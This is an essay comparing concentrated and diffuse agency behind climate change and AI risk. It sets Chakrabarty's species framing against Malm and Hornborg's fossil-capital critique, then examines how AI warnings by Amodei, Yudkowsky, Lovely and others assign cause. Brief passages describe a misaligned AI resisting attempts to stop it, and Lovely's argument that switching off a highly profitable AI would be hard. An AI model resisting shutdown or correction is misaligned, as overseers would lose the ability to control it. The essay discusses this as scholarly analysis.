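# Who causes AI risk and who causes climate change: concentrated and diffuse agency compared

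## The dispute over humanity as the cause of climate change

People cause both climate change and the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on both often name "humanity" as the responsible party. They say that humanity has warmed the planet and is building machines that it may fail to control. Species framing means describing a danger as something that humanity as a whole causes, suffers or must respond to. Historians of climate change have argued about this framing since 2009, largely over causal agency, which is the power to bring about an outcome through one's own actions. Causal agency is concentrated when few people or organisations hold it and diffuse when many do.

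Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. To train a model, engineers use specialised chips to run huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers until the network performs well. Training at the frontier costs so much that only a few firms do it, most of them in the United States and China. Developers don't write out a model's goals line by line. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and the model can end up with aims that fitted the rewards but differ from what the developers wanted. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The fear is that a very capable one could do enormous harm and resist attempts to stop it.

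A critic who knows the climate dispute will object to calling AI humanity's shared danger, because most of humanity has played no part in developing it. On one view this objection is stronger for AI than for coal, because a few firms in two countries lead development. On the opposite view it is weaker, because a misaligned AI would be a non-human agent with no loyalty to its owners and would threaten them along with everyone else. The essays that started the climate dispute do not discuss AI, so both views are extrapolations from an argument about fossil fuels, and some parts of that argument apply to AI better than others.

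### Chakrabarty's four theses

Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian best known for his work on colonialism and its aftermath, published "The Climate of History: Four Theses" in *Critical Inquiry* in 2009. Eurozine also carries the text, as *The climate of history*. Chakrabarty had spent twenty-five years reading theories of globalisation, Marxist analysis of capital and postcolonial criticism, but found that none of it had really prepared him to make sense of global warming.

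Chakrabarty's opening thesis is that climate science has broken down the old division between human history and natural history. R. G. Collingwood had defended the division by arguing that events in nature have no "inside", no thoughts that a historian could reconstruct. Stalin and the French historian Fernand Braudel both assumed that the environment changes too slowly to have much of a history. Chakrabarty replies that humans, who have always been biological agents as individuals and in groups, have also become geological agents. They could do so "only historically and collectively", once they were numerous enough and had powerful enough technology to alter the atmosphere and the oceans.

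The next thesis concerns the Anthropocene, a name that the chemist Paul Crutzen and his collaborator Eugene Stoermer proposed in 2000 for an epoch in which humans are a main influence on the planet's environment. Geologists voted in 2024 against making it a formal epoch, but the word remains in general use. Historians have mostly written about the period since 1750 as a story of freedom, including rights, the end of slavery and decolonisation, but it is also the period of coal, oil and gas. Chakrabarty observes that most modern freedoms have used a great deal of energy, and that the philosophers of freedom never noticed the geological power people were acquiring at the same time.

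The third thesis drew most of the criticism. Chakrabarty thinks that critiques of capitalism are still needed, and that climate change may well sharpen the inequalities they describe. But he argues that while a history of capital can explain how industry came to burn so much coal, it cannot explain why a few degrees of warming should be a disaster for human beings. That explanation begins about ten thousand years ago, at the end of the last ice age, when the temperature settled into a range in which grasses such as wheat and barley could grow. This made farming possible, and later everything that depends on farming. The Earth's orbit and tilt caused this change, and people had no control over it. A different economic system would not change the temperatures at which a society's crops fail. Chakrabarty calls such conditions boundary parameters of human existence and writes that they "are independent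 of capitalism or socialism".

Chakrabarty uses "species" to mean human beings as one form of life that depends on others. The term matters less to the essay's argument than some hostile readers have supposed. He denies that anything inherent in the human species led to fossil fuels. He follows the historian Kenneth Pomeranz in treating the move from wood to coal as full of accidents, and says of the Anthropocene that "we have stumbled into it" through industrial civilisation. He also raises the critics' question of why a word like "mankind" should include the world's poor, whose carbon footprint is small, when the blame belongs to rich nations and to the richer classes in poor ones.

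Chakrabarty's last thesis sets a limit on the idea of humanity as a species. Historians can reconstruct what factory work was like for the people who did it, but nobody has ever experienced being a species. We can only infer that the species exists, so its history cannot be built on common memory or feeling. Chakrabarty therefore ends with a "negative universal history", an idea he takes from an unpublished paper by Antonio Vasquez-Arroyo on the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Walter Benjamin. Universal histories such as Hegel's usually gather all peoples into a single movement. Chakrabarty's version is negative because its "we" is held together only by a catastrophe that all its members face. He writes that it calls for a global politics "without the myth of a global identity", and it does not erase the differences between groups.

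### Malm and Hornborg's reply

The best-known reply came from Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, two human ecologists at Lund University in Sweden. In *The geology of mankind?* (2014), they criticize the whole Anthropocene narrative, which they describe as the story of a species rising to power over the Earth through evolved traits, above all the ability to handle fire. They call the use of the species category "analytically flawed, as well as inimical to action". Their fossil-capital objection is that a small class, not the human species, created and maintains the fossil economy. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013), Malm had defined a fossil economy as one whose growth depends on burning more and more fossil fuel and therefore increases its carbon dioxide emissions.

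The objection contains four premises. The numbering is not Malm and Hornborg's.

1. A small part of humanity created the fossil economy and maintains it.
2. The motives of this small part came from its economic position and not from human nature.
3. The harm falls unequally.
4. Naming the species as the agent hides all this and weakens action.

Malm and Hornborg write provocatively of "a clique of white British men" who used steam power as a weapon against much of the rest of the world. Their underlying point is that only factory owners could decide what would power the machines, and they were a tiny minority even in Britain.

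*The Anthropocene Myth*, a popular article (Malm, 2015), states the claim about motives most clearly. Malm grants that nobody could have burned coal on a large scale without first mastering fire, but argues that a necessary condition is not yet a cause. He says that learning to walk at the age of one does not explain why he dances salsa today. Likewise, a trait that every society has always had cannot explain why one society broke away from the others and built something new. He adds a case from northern India, where British colonisers in the early nineteenth century found that local people already knew how to dig coal and burn it for heat but had little interest in doing so. The British wanted the coal for their steamboats, and when no workers volunteered for the mines, they forced farmers into the pits as indentured labour.

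The 2014 paper brings in unequal harm when it states that inequalities within the species are "part and parcel" of the ecological crisis. Unequal harm also underlies the most quoted exchange in the dispute, over whether the rich have lifeboats. But who suffers is a separate question from who acted. A tenant who carelessly leaves a pan on the stove may be the only cause of a fire that destroys every flat in the building, including his own.

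The last premise is a prediction about politics. "If everyone is to blame, then no one is," Malm writes. He argues that if warming follows from human nature, there is no opponent to defeat and no social arrangement to change, which leaves only a technical fix or despair. He cites Crutzen and the writer Mark Lynas, who favour geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who thinks it is too late to stop climate change. This is the least supported of the four premises, because his examples are three authors and he has no evidence about how the wider public responds to the word "humanity".

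### Steam in the British cotton mills

The historical case rests on early industrial Britain's very large share of world emissions. Malm puts it at more than 60 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as late as 1850, using the national emissions series compiled by Boden, Marland and Andres. The current version of that series, Appalachian State University's *Global, Regional, and National Fossil-Fuel CO2 Emissions*, has estimates by country back to 1751. Similarly, the World Resources Institute's *The History of Carbon Dioxide Emissions* reports that the United Kingdom emitted nearly six times as much in 1850 as the second-largest emitter. The usual figure for 1825 is 80 per cent. Benjamin Kunkel gives it in his 2017 London Review of Books essay on Malm's book *Fossil Capital*, as does Vernadsky (2021) in a hostile review, *Malm's "Fossil Capital"*. Neither writer names a dataset, so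 the 1825 share is less secure than the one for 1850.

A country's share of emissions does not show which class within it was responsible. British households had burned coal for centuries, and in 1800 domestic heating still took between half and two thirds of the supply. By quantity, then, ordinary people did most of the burning. Malm answers that home fires could never have produced a fossil economy, because demand for domestic heating rose only as fast as the population. In his account, emissions could grow without limit only after coal began to drive machinery, because every expansion of production then required more coal. James Watt patented an engine suited to this in 1784. For Malm, the decisive question is why manufacturers bought it, which they first did in large numbers in the cotton industry.

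British cotton manufacturers were slow to adopt steam. The Robinson brothers installed the first Watt steam engine in a cotton mill in 1786, but found the coal too expensive and returned to water power. By 1800, British cotton mills had 84 engines from Watt's firm, Boulton & Watt, compared with about a thousand water wheels. Steam caught up with water power and overtook it only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

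One well-established explanation for the turn to coal is scarcity. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that an economy living off the land must eventually run short of energy, and that coal released Britain from this limit. Richard Wilkinson argued that as the population grew, good sites for mills ran out and steam power made up the shortfall. If Wilkinson is right, the mill owners were responding to a pressure that affected the whole population and would affect any growing one, so it would be reasonable enough to speak of humans in general as the cause of climate change.

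Malm's evidence against a scarcity of water power is strong. He relies on a 1983 study in which Robert Gordon reconstructed the rivers of the English textile districts, leaving out any site that would have cost too much to develop. In 1838 mills used 3.4 per cent of the available power on the Irwell, 1.7 per cent on the Derwent, and 7.2 per cent on the Spodden, the most heavily exploited of eleven rivers. Steam was no more powerful than water. An engine of 60 horsepower was unusual in the 1820s, when several great water mills had a capacity of 300 to 500. Steam was no cheaper either. The historian Stanley Chapman estimated that a unit of horsepower in a cotton mill in 1840 cost £86 for steam and £59 for water. In 1849 the manager of Quarry Bank, a large water-powered mill, calculated that replacing his wheel with an engine of 100 horsepower would cost an extra £274 a year.

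Malm argues that owners chose steam, though it cost more than water, because it gave them "power over labour". In Kunkel's account of the argument, a water mill had to stand by a river, often far from any town. The owner had to bring in workers, many of them poorhouse apprentices, and pay to house and feed them in colonies beside the mill. Replacements were hard to find, so he could not easily dismiss anyone who went on strike or broke a machine, and some workers ran away. A steam engine could stand in a town, where there were more people looking for work than jobs and workers paid for their own keep. Limits on working hours also favoured steam. When the working day was long, an owner could make up for a dry spell by working people harder when the river ran full, but the ten-hour day, which became law in 1847, made every idle hour more expensive. Shared reservoirs could have evened out the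 flow, and such a scheme was planned on the Irwell in the early 1830s, but it required rival firms to cooperate.

Vernadsky, a Marxist himself, finds this exaggerated. Workers in the steam-powered towns soon proved militant, which makes steam look like a poor means of controlling them. Nor did capitalists choose steam together. Some owners tried it because they expected higher profits, and others copied them after seeing them prosper. He thinks profit and competition are enough to explain the whole change. He may be right about the cotton industry, but the premise about motives still holds, because profit under competition is also a motive that comes from an economic position. Hunter-gatherers do not have it, and neither did the mill hands. A revival of the scarcity theory would damage the premise, but Gordon's figures count against that theory for the 1830s.

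Vernadsky points out that Malm concedes that Britain's rivers could not have powered all its industries up to the late twentieth century, and that two centuries of growth in the world's economy and population would have been impossible without fossil fuels. The steam example is therefore good evidence of how the fossil economy began, but much weaker evidence of why so many different societies have kept it going.

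### What Chakrabarty concedes

Chakrabarty has given his critics much the same answer several times. He grants most of what they say about blame. In the Eurozine text he accepts the historical role of the richer, mainly Western nations in emitting greenhouse gases, and says that talk of species is no argument against "common but differentiated responsibility", the principle in climate diplomacy that every state has a duty to act and rich states have a larger one. Chakrabarty (2022), in *Author's Response*, more generally calls capital, empire, slavery and racism "a necessary but insufficient framework" for understanding the human predicament.

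In *Whose Anthropocene?*, Chakrabarty (2016) objects to being grouped with the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had urged people to see themselves as a unified species and act rationally as one. He thinks this advice is hard to follow because nobody can experience being a species, and he repeats that scholars should be wary of "universals" that hide particular interests. But he maintains that unchecked climate change affects everyone, rich and poor, though in different ways.

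The two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. Chakrabarty never held that human nature caused global warming, and the part of the objection that attacks this idea applies more to Crutzen and the natural scientists than to him. His main claim, that the conditions for human life do not depend on any economic system, is compatible with all of Malm's history of the cotton mills.

The objection is right on one point. After granting that a minority did most of the damage, Chakrabarty writes in the 2009 essay that climate change shows "the effects of our actions as a species". The boundary parameters do not support that phrase, because they show only that humans are vulnerable as a species, which does not mean they acted as one. By 2016 he had a partial defence, that all humans now put pressure on the biosphere, the rich and the poor in different ways and for different reasons. But many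 unequal contributions added together still do not amount to an action by the species.

### Four roles for "humanity"

Much of the confusion comes from using "humanity" for four different roles: the cause of a danger, its victim, the beneficiary of whatever produces it, and the party that has to respond. None of the writers above separates the roles this way, but doing so makes their arguments fairly easy to sort, and the fossil-capital objection may hold for one role but not another. It also makes the rival views about AI look less contradictory. People who think the objection is stronger for AI are mostly talking about the cause, while those who think it is weaker are mostly talking about the victims. The second group also proposes a possible cause that has no equivalent in the history of coal, the AI itself.

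The objection is strongest against the claim that humanity caused climate change, since even Chakrabarty gives up the idea that human nature drove the species to coal. It is harder to say how small the responsible group was, because that depends on when the story starts. *Not all Humans*, by the philosopher Hasana Sharp, compares several versions. Malm and Hornborg begin with steam and trace responsibility to a few British manufacturers. The historian Jason Moore begins around 1450 and includes the Spanish and Dutch empires, plantation slavery and mining. The geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin begin with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. Sharp agrees that humanity is no "unitary super-agent", but adds that capitalism could not have become dominant without the daily activity of millions of consumers, workers and small entrepreneurs. A minority could therefore have made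 the decisive choices and still have needed many other people to carry them out.

"Humanity" is easier to defend as a description of climate change's victims than of its causes. Climate change can harm everyone even if it harms some people more than others. Excluding the rich from the victims would require showing that they can escape the harm, and the fact that harm is unequal does not show that they can.

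The evidence on who benefits from industrial energy is mixed. Malm and Hornborg argue, in a passage that Sharp quotes, that the affluence of the rich world could never extend to the whole species, because it depends on large differences in wages and prices between populations. Chakrabarty, however, observes that modern freedoms run on energy and that many people outside the West have wanted them. In the 2022 response he cites B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's Dalits (the castes that others treated as untouchable), who thought that a democratic society should demand "machinery, and more machinery" so that ordinary people could have leisure and culture. Although people who want a benefit may not receive it, their wanting it makes it harder to describe industrial energy as something that a few people wanted and imposed on the rest.

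A correct account of what caused climate change settles little about who must respond to it. Sharp criticises Malm and Hornborg for writing a prosecutor's brief. A list of culprits is useful for claiming compensation, which she thinks would be just, but she doubts that it would change much else. If some capitalists and their heirs were bankrupted, new ones would take their place because the system that made them would still exist. She points out that Marx refused to hold individual capitalists responsible for the social relations that had shaped them. She also fears that blaming one class in one country lets everyone else feel absolved, whereas Malm fears that blaming everyone absolves the guilty. Malm can cite local revolts against pipelines and fracking, from Alaska to the Niger Delta, in which people organised against an opponent they could name. Sharp's own view, which she calls a wager,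 is that people mobilise better when they see many causes and many places to intervene. She accepts the fossil-capital objection about the cause, but still wants a response from a movement much broader than the victims of a single class.

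## What "humanity" means in warnings about AI

The fossil-capital objection applies to warnings about AI only if the people who issue them treat humanity as the cause of the danger. Many of them write about "humanity", "human extinction" or "everyone", but a writer can think AI could kill everyone without thinking that everyone is building it. Five well-known texts from 2023 to 2026, by authors ranging from campaigners to a pope, use these words in quite different ways. Only one of them, by the head of an AI company, clearly makes humanity the cause.

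### Five warnings

The oldest of the five is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

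The sentence does not use the word "humanity", but the extinction it warns of is that of the human species, so humanity is the victim. Humanity also has to respond, if "a global priority" means a priority for the whole world. The sentence names only "AI" as the cause. Its comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics do not clarify who would be responsible, because nuclear war would follow from the decisions of a few governments, while most pandemics have begun without anyone deciding anything. The vagueness may have been necessary to get the signatures. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, presents the statement as an attempt to "open up discussion" of risks that people find hard to raise. The heads of three frontier developers signed it, and they probably would not have done so if it had named frontier developers as the source of the risk.

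The second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), more directly calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". Hinton signed this one too, alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories.

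According to a short paragraph of context, "many leading AI companies" have the stated goal of building superintelligence. Human beings appear as those who might lose their economic usefulness, their freedom or their lives, and the public as a party whose consent the companies would need. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls superintelligence "a strategic goal determined by a privileged few". This resembles Malm's argument about steam, and the signatory also accepts the warning about extinction.

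Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The cause of the disaster is "anyone" who builds superintelligence, rather than humanity as a whole or a particular class. They argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whether a firm, a government or a charity built it. In their view, the builder's identity and motives make no difference to the outcome, whereas Malm cares a great deal about who installed the steam engines and why.

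Yudkowsky's history shows how hard it can be to separate the people who warn about AI from those who help build it. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, recounts that at seventeen Yudkowsky published a manifesto calling for a digital superintelligence to solve humanity's problems, and changed his mind about the danger only over the following decade. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him with doing more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a human at almost any intellectual task. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find early funding and had been "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI.

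The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope's first formal letter on Catholic teaching, has the subtitle "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". This again makes human beings the potential victims, but as individuals, and AI could wrong a great many people without endangering the species. The subtitle identifies no culprit, but the date of the letter may hint at one. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the conflict between capital and labour and condemned employers who exploited their workers. By choosing that anniversary, Leo was presumably distinguishing owners from employees rather than treating AI as a matter for the human race in general.

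Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives humanity by far the largest role. It came out on 26 January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on it the same day. Amodei begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He thinks people are now entering a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". Towards the end he imagines the same story on thousands of planets, where species learn to use tools, industrialise, survive nuclear weapons and finally make machines that think.

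In this story humanity has all four of the roles that the climate dispute conflates. It is the victim of threats from several directions, and it stands to gain a far better world if it survives them. It must also respond, and Amodei writes that success will depend on its character and determination. Finally, it is the cause, since Amodei thinks the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment "humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps from "when we first learned to control fire".

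The narrative that Malm and Hornborg attacked also begins with fire. Malm answered that a necessary condition is not yet a cause, but Amodei is making a stronger claim. He thinks that once people had the transistor, somebody was bound to build AI, because the recipe is simple and because if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. But he also calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and he wants democracies to withhold them from China to gain a few years. If export controls can do that, then identifiable people still decide who builds the technology, when, and with how much care. AI might still be inevitable in the long run, but the control of fire would explain very little about how it arrives.

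One of Amodei's best-known lines is that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He does not say who will hand it over, though his own company is one of the few that could. Quartz remarked that the warning came "from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei does discuss AI companies elsewhere in the essay. He ranks them fourth among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres, and admits that this is awkward for a chief executive to write. He warns that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers, doubts that ordinary corporate governance is up to the job, and believes that only legislation can deal with firms that neglect safety. He writes mainly about humanity as a whole at the start and end of the essay, and about particular states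 and firms in between, where he discusses what to do.

| Text | Author's position | Role of humanity | Stated source of the danger | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Campaigning nonprofit; heads of frontier developers also signed | Victim; has to respond | AI | "the risk of extinction from AI" |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Researchers who campaign against building superintelligence | Victim | Whoever builds it, and the AI itself | "Everyone Dies" |
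| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Campaigning nonprofit; scientists and public figures signed | Victim; has to consent | Leading AI companies | "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" |
| Amodei, 2026 | Head of a frontier developer | Cause, victim, beneficiary and responder | Humanity's inventions; AI systems; states, firms and individuals who misuse them | "test who we are as a species" |
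| *Magnifica Humanitas* (Vatican), 2026 | Head of the Catholic Church | Victim, as individual persons | None in the title or subtitle | "safeguarding the human person" |

### Campaigners and company leaders

All three campaigning texts cast humanity as the victim, but only the *Statement on Superintelligence* identifies the companies as the builders. The one-sentence 2023 statement names no cause. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about "anyone" who builds superintelligence, and treat the companies as only the most likely to do so.

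The second expectation fits Amodei very well, and it also fits two men with very different views. Lovely reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution" and has dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who used to work at Google DeepMind, has said that "we should not resist succession". Amodei would strongly object to both remarks, since his essay aims to help humanity survive. Yet all three men describe the arrival of AI as an event in the life of a species, and disagree only about whether the species should survive it.

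Not every company leader talks like this. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He mentioned companies, not the human species. Five prominent texts and a handful of remarks are too few to establish how an industry talks. At most, they support the claim that some of its leading figures talk about AI in terms of the human species and that the campaigners in the table do not.

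The objection therefore applies less widely here than in the climate dispute. It does not apply to most of these warnings, because they describe humanity as being in danger, not as being responsible. Where it does apply, it may be more pointed than it was in the climate dispute. Paul Crutzen, who traced global warming to "mankind", was an atmospheric chemist, whereas Amodei traces AI to humanity while running one of the firms that a critic would name instead. That does not make him wrong, but it gives readers an additional reason to check his claim.

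Malm complained that blaming everyone amounts to blaming no one. The 2023 statement raises a different problem, because its signatories don't assign blame at all. If Malm is right that people need an opponent before they will act, leaving out the cause could do as much harm as getting it wrong. But the omission probably helped persuade the heads of the AI companies to sign, and a warning from people who are building AI is harder to dismiss as alarmism.

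### Critics who name the firms

Several writers on the left make a version of Malm and Hornborg's case about AI. The Nation, for example, has published the argument that the threat is Silicon Valley and not AI. A critic who says this could mean that AI will not cause extinction, and that talk of extinction distracts people from what the firms are doing now. The critic could also mean that AI might well cause extinction and that the firms would be to blame. Only the second claim parallels the fossil-capital objection, since Malm and Hornborg never doubted that the planet was warming.

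The sceptical version is common among researchers in "AI ethics", a field that studies the harm that existing systems do. Lovely interviewed several of them, including the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. Most expected more racial discrimination in prison and loan decisions, working conditions like those in an Amazon warehouse, and a richer and more entrenched technological elite, rather than extinction or complete technological unemployment. They often complained that the extinction story exaggerates what the firms' products can do and distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing.

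The charge of exaggeration looks weaker now than when it was made. According to Amodei, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic around the time of those interviews, but by January 2026 it was making progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. The other predictions do not depend on AI being weak. A more capable system could entrench an elite more thoroughly, whether or not it threatened anyone's life. These critics therefore have a good case that the word "humanity" can hide unequal harm in the present, but it does not follow that the larger danger is imaginary. Some supporters of the extinction warning told Lovely that AI can do harm now and also end the world later.

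In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy even "if AI works as intended", because it only has to strengthen existing trends, above all the concentration of capital. Butterick is a writer, programmer and lawyer who discovered in 2022 that AI companies had trained their models on his work. He is willing to assume that AI will make most people materially better off in the near term, and his argument doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The extinction in his title is that of a political order, which humanity could survive losing. This is a serious argument about the power of AI companies, but it can't be used to determine who would be responsible for a misaligned AI, because it assumes that AI works as intended.

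The journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that AI could cause human extinction and blames AI firms for the risk. His Jacobin essay took five months and draws on conversations with about three dozen people. Its argument is unusual for a left-wing magazine, since the left had mostly written about AI in terms of discrimination and lost jobs and had been, as he puts it, conspicuously quiet about the possibility that it could kill everyone. Lovely takes his account of the danger from the people who fear it most. They worry that an AI would treat humans as an obstacle to its goals, much as the builders of a hydroelectric dam treat an anthill in the valley they will flood.

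Lovely argues in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary with long extracts, that capitalism makes this worse. The vast majority of the money in AI goes into making it more capable, more autonomous and more profitable. An obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages, no breaks and no risk of a union, which is close to what Malm thinks the mill owners hoped to get from steam. Profit also weakens the most popular answer to the danger, switching the machine off. Lovely argues that an AI capable of endangering everyone would probably also be worth more than anything else on Earth, and that unplugging it would be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. This matters for the comparison with coal because it connects the firms' economic position to the extinction risk itself, which exists partly because owners would lose a fortune by switching the machine off.

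Some of Lovely's friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He agrees that corporations already pursue a reward ruthlessly at the expense of everything else. A sceptic takes this to mean that the fear of AI is a confused fear of capitalism, but Lovely thinks that people who have spent their lives studying one powerful system that ignores human welfare ought to be among the first to worry about another.

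Lovely concludes that the quarrel between those who fear extinction and those who fear present harms hides a more important divide, between people trying to make AI "more profitable" and people trying to make it "more human". For him, humanity is the victim and a few rich firms are the cause, and he sees no conflict between the two claims. Chakrabarty and Malm each hold half of that position. As evidence that most people did not ask for this, Lovely cites polls in the United States and Britain in which strong majorities said they did not want AI at or beyond the human level. Chakrabarty could point out that people outside the West had wanted industrial energy. It is harder to make the same reply about AI, although the polls were about a technology that nobody had yet used.

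Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discusses Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, whose subtitle describes the AI industry's "trillion-dollar race to replace us". The "us" cannot include the industry. Chakrabarty's "we" is united only by a shared catastrophe, whereas Lovely's "us" also has an opponent, which Malm thought a movement needed. The publisher's description of the book even claims that "almost none of us" want the transformation to succeed.

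This case is weakest on motive. Lovely himself observes that many of the earliest people to take the extinction risk seriously went on to found AI companies, and the young Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to abolish hunger and death. Cotton manufacturers had no comparable fears or hopes when they bought steam engines. Profit may still explain where most of the money goes, but dividing the profitable from the human does not show on which side those founders and the young Yudkowsky belong.

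### Katzenstein on warming and AI

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025), a chapter by the Cornell political scientist Peter Katzenstein, is one of the few scholarly works to treat the two dangers together. Katzenstein compares them as problems of knowledge. He distinguishes a "small world", in which people can calculate risks, from a "large world", in which they cannot even list the possible outcomes. He thinks experts on both subjects keep mistaking the large world for the small one. Economists have put precise costs on warming although nobody can estimate the worst outcomes, and people in Silicon Valley quote a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in catastrophe, as though they had some way of measuring it. He also argues that in both cases humans are part of the system they are changing, and that it changes them in turn.

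Katzenstein also considers how AI could affect climate change. AI needs a great deal of electricity, and he cites a projection that demand from data centres will grow by 160 per cent by 2030. But AI might also save energy, for instance by planning more efficient flights or running buildings better, and he thinks no one can yet say which effect will be larger.

Responsibility gets much less attention, and he treats it unevenly. On climate, he reports the critics' view that the stronger parts of humanity caused the damage while the weaker parts suffer the consequences, along with their proposals to rename the Anthropocene the "Capitalocene", the "Eurocene" or the "Plantationocene". He recognizes that the choice of a starting date affects who gets the blame. When he discusses AI technology and whether machines could become conscious, he does not ask whether the same criticism applies. He calls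 both warming and AI products of humanity's activity, yet he also writes that American capitalism is speeding up the development of AI, and he accuses Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs of being carefree about a possible catastrophe "of their own making". He does not explain how the cause can be the whole species in the first description and a few firms in the other two.

He comes closest to comparing agency directly when he says that in the present century "neither the engine of change nor its consequence" can any longer be located in one part of the world. He means this to cover both warming and AI. His own figures, however, show AI spending concentrated in two countries. He puts the global total for 2021 at 80 billion dollars, half of it in the United States and a quarter in China.

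## How many actors cause each danger

The fossil-capital objection begins with the claim that a small part of humanity created the fossil economy and maintains it. A critic of the AI companies can make the same claim about AI, and Katzenstein's spending figures suggest that the critic would be right. But the number of actors depends heavily on which stage of the supply chain one counts. Oil passes from a well to a refinery to a driver. An AI model needs chip factories, data centres, a developer and paying customers. A single company does all the work at one stage of the AI chain, while another stage involves more than a billion people.

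### Producers and burners of fossil fuel

Climate change seems to have the fewest culprits when one counts the companies that extract fossil fuels. In 2013 Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute released a database of these producers called Carbon Majors, which the British think tank InfluenceMap now updates every year. InfluenceMap multiplies each producer's output of coal, oil, gas or cement by a standard factor for the carbon dioxide (CO2) that each product gives off. Its *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes more than half of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 producers. Five years earlier it took 38 producers to reach half, and Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* puts the number for 2023 at 36. Mergers explain part of the change, but the biggest producers have also raised their output.

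Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions that InfluenceMap tracks come from customers burning the fuel they buy. If a German haulier fills a lorry with diesel made from Saudi oil, the method assigns the CO2 from the exhaust to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and none of it to the haulier. Assigning it all to the haulier would be just as reasonable, because the CO2 would not exist without both of them. Counting by producer makes 32 organisations responsible for half of the problem, whereas counting by user spreads responsibility across the billions of people who drive, heat their homes and use electricity.

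Malm's history does not settle whether to count those who extract fossil fuels or those who burn them. His mill owners bought their coal, so InfluenceMap's method would attribute the CO2 from their engines to the collieries. Malm blames the mill owners because they decided what would drive the machines. Their closest equivalents today are probably the firms and governments that build power stations, steelworks and car factories. Carbon Majors does not count those decisions, so the figure of 32 is only a rough substitute for the number of actors who make them.

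The 32 producers also differ somewhat from the class that Malm and Hornborg had in mind, because many of the people who run them owe their position to politics and not to capital. States own 16 of the 20 largest producers. In 2024, state-owned companies accounted for between 53 and 54 per cent of the world's fossil CO2, and investor-owned companies for 23.7 per cent. The five largest state companies accounted for 18 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, the companies usually blamed. The largest entry in InfluenceMap's historical table, which goes back to 1854, is the Soviet Union. The claim about a small part of humanity still holds, because a few ministers and managers control a great deal of carbon.

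Fossil fuel burning is unequal too. *Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019* (2022), by the economist Lucas Chancel, estimated that the highest-emitting tenth of the world's population produced 48 per cent of emissions in 2019, while the lowest-emitting half produced 12 per cent. Most of the emissions it assigned to the top 1 per cent came from their investments rather than their consumption. *Climate Plunder*, a report for Oxfam by Dabi, Maitland and Nilsson Lewis (2025), likewise distinguishes the carbon that the rich emit from the pollution that they finance. Investments blur the line between producers and burners, since an oil company, its shareholder and a motorist may all be responsible for the same tonne of CO2. Even so, the highest-emitting tenth included about 770 million people, so it was not a small group.

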